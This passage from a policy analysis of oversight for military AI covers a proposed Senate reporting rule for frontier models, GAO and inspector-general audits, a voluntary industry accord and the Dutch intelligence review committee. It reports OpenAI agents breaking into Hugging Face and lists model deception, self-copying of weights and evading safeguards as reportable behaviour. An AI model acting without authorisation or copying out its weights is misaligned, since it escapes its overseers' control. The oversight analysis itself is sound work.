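No final text had been published, so it was impossible to say which AI provisions had survived. Incident reporting was probably the most likely to survive because both chambers' drafts included it. Both drafts also covered autonomous weapons, but the Senate's rules were far more detailed, so the negotiators had more to settle. The 30-day framework appeared in the House draft, while the Senate committee proposed a broader system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed".

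### Reporting what a model does

The House programme starts with an incident inside the Pentagon. Developers often discover alarming behaviour earlier, during their own tests, and S. 4656 would make them report it. Senator Gillibrand (2026), in *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, proposes a new clause for the Pentagon's AI contracts that covers "materially concerning model behavior". The term includes:

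- a material increase in the model's ability to attack computer systems or get round safeguards
- deceptive behaviour
- capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons
- automated research in national security fields or towards more powerful AI
- actions the model takes on its own without authorisation
- any other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, staff or systems

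A developer would have to report such behaviour within seven days of discovering it. The deadline would be 72 hours for the theft of a model's weights, an attempt by the model to copy its own weights out, or tampering with its training data or safety filters. The defense secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

If this had been law in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face even if the Pentagon didn't use the model involved. The clause would cover any model the contractor develops, and the break-in was plainly an unauthorised action. Congress would have known within two weeks of the discovery.

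The bill applies only to developers and suppliers of models that the defense secretary has designated as frontier models, so a secretary who designated none would receive no reports. Companies must report behaviour only if they haven't already disclosed it to the Pentagon, so a developer could state at the outset that its model sometimes deceives testers, then argue that later cases are not new. A report also wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

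Another part of the bill comes closer to doing that. Before the Pentagon used AI in certain high-consequence roles, such as recommending targets, an under secretary or someone at least as senior would have to confirm in writing that the system had realistic tests, a legal review, a fallback plan and adequate logs. Congress would get 15 days' notice, or notice up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. But the Pentagon would have to give notice only for the first deployment in each category, so it could report one target-recommending tool and then add a second, less reliable one without notifying Congress again.

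Gillibrand's bill also goes further than most on domestic surveillance. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match an American's identity across databases, map the person's contacts and movements, or compile a dossier. In the location-data example, it would forbid the step that turns anonymous phone records into named profiles. The bill has exceptions for cybersecurity, consent, and specific, credible threats to the department, and officials could interpret the last one broadly.

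### What auditors find

GAO audits AI systems using a framework it published in 2021, which covers their governance, data, performance and monitoring. It applied the framework in a February 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security. The department's public inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told GAO that one of them wasn't AI.

The other was a tool that looks for personal details in cyber threat reports so that analysts can remove them before sharing the reports. GAO compared the department's documents and its officials' accounts with 11 practices from the framework. The department had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. It had not recorded the source of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether that data was reliable. The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

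This is useful, but GAO audited how the department managed the tool and did not measure how many personal details the tool missed. An agency that carefully managed a bad tool could do well in such an audit. GAO's October 2026 report on military AI had a similar limit, because it relied on officials' answers. Those officials had no obvious reason to invent problems, so the gaps they admitted are credible, but their assurances deserve more caution.

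Auditors can also warn of risks before they finish a review. In January 2026 the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs published a preliminary memorandum on two AI chat tools that the department's health service allowed staff to use with patient information. The office found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks these tools posed to patients, and that the officials in charge of AI had authorised them without coordinating with the department's patient safety centre. It issued the memorandum before finishing its review because patients could be harmed in the meantime, though it did not report that any had been.

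Agencies often accept auditors' recommendations and then take years to act on them, and the Pentagon has been slow to carry out even its own plan for responsible AI. Auditors can report the delay and check again the following year, but someone else has to impose consequences.

### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise them. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

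An external auditor could still check things that government inspectors struggle to learn, such as whether the model the Pentagon received is the one the developer tested, whether the filters were switched on, and whether staff passed serious test results to their managers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can do this kind of technical work within weeks if the company gives them access.

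The accord puts the auditor inside the company, but many of the decisions that matter happen inside the government. An auditor of OpenAI would not see why an officer approved a strike. The auditor also depends on the company for business, and the company can choose a more agreeable firm next year. Palantir is not one of the accord's six signatories.

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which Congress partly addressed in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The board can fine those firms or bar them from the work. AI auditors have no such supervisor and no settled standards for what a clean audit means.

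The government could make parts of the accord enforceable by writing them into its contracts. A contract could require an audit before each major new version, give the purchasing agency and GAO the full report, and let the agency suspend the model if the company refused access. The company would then owe the agency an audit even if the accord lapsed. But an agency that didn't want to know what an audit would find could decline to enforce the term.

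### A Dutch committee with binding powers

The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, the CTIVD, has much stronger powers. It supervises both the civilian and the military service and can search their computer systems directly, without waiting for an agency to choose which files to hand over.

In 2022 the committee's complaints division considered a complaint from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, about five bulk datasets containing information on millions of people, most of whom would never interest an intelligence service. The services had to delete data they had not found relevant within a fixed period, but had avoided this by declaring whole datasets relevant. The division issued a binding decision that keeping the datasets was unlawful and ordered the services to destroy them.

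A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 lets the committee stop certain ongoing intelligence operations, though the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Parliament paired this power with looser rules for approving some operations in advance, because the services had complained that the old rules made them too slow.

The CTIVD does better on the four conditions than any body in the American table. It can find a system without being told about it, has technical staff, can give binding orders in some cases, and doesn't answer to the ministers who run the services. If a Dutch military intelligence office bought location data and profiled people who had attended a march, the committee could see the files and an outside group could complain. In the same case, an American privacy board could only advise the office to stop, even with a full membership.

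Its authority covers only the intelligence services, though. It doesn't approve weapons or review the army's choice of targets, so it offers no ready model for overseeing the part of Maven that matters most in a war. It also serves a much smaller country and oversees two main services, compared with the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community.

### Secrecy and speed

Military officers have good reasons to worry about outside review. An enemy who learned that a targeting tool confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers would use fuel trucks as decoys. Each additional person with access to a secret might leak it, and a commander under attack can't wait for a committee to meet.

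Congress already oversees activities at least as sensitive as these. The law requires the president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees, though in extraordinary circumstances the president may limit the report to eight senior members of Congress. GAO and the inspectors general have staff with security clearances. Reviewers of a targeting tool require the same precautions as the engineers who built it, many of whom work for private companies.

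The need for speed is a better argument against requiring approval for each decision than against requiring it for a type of use. Reviewers could settle in advance which model may recommend which kinds of target, under what conditions and with what fallback. A commander could then act within those limits without seeking further approval. Even the 15 days' notice in Gillibrand's bill would fit inside the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, if the Pentagon sent the notice halfway through.

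Detailed checks can come later, without making commanders wait, provided the system kept logs. Suppose an inspector general's team drew 400 strikes at random from the 13,000 in Iran and spent four hours on each. The review would take 1,600 hours, or four weeks for a team of ten. The team would expect to find about four strikes on the wrong target if the overall error rate was 1 percent, and about 20 if it was 5 percent. A sample of this size would therefore be enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. Some strikes would take much longer to investigate, especially where inspectors couldn't visit the site.

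If somebody has the power to suspend a faulty system, a review after it has killed people can prevent more deaths from the same fault. Such a review can't replace testing before deployment, because it comes too late for the people already killed.

Secrecy also limits what overseers can do with what they learn. Foushee would partly address this by requiring the Pentagon to publish an unclassified summary of its AI risk review within 30 days of sending the full report to Congress. The Pentagon could also publish how many waivers it had granted and systems it had suspended while revealing very little to an enemy.

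A legislator who knows about an abuse may be unable to build support for ending it unless some information about it is public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but classification rules prevented him from explaining why. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of people. The privacy board, which had a quorum at the time, reported in January 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended the bulk collection by statute in 2015.
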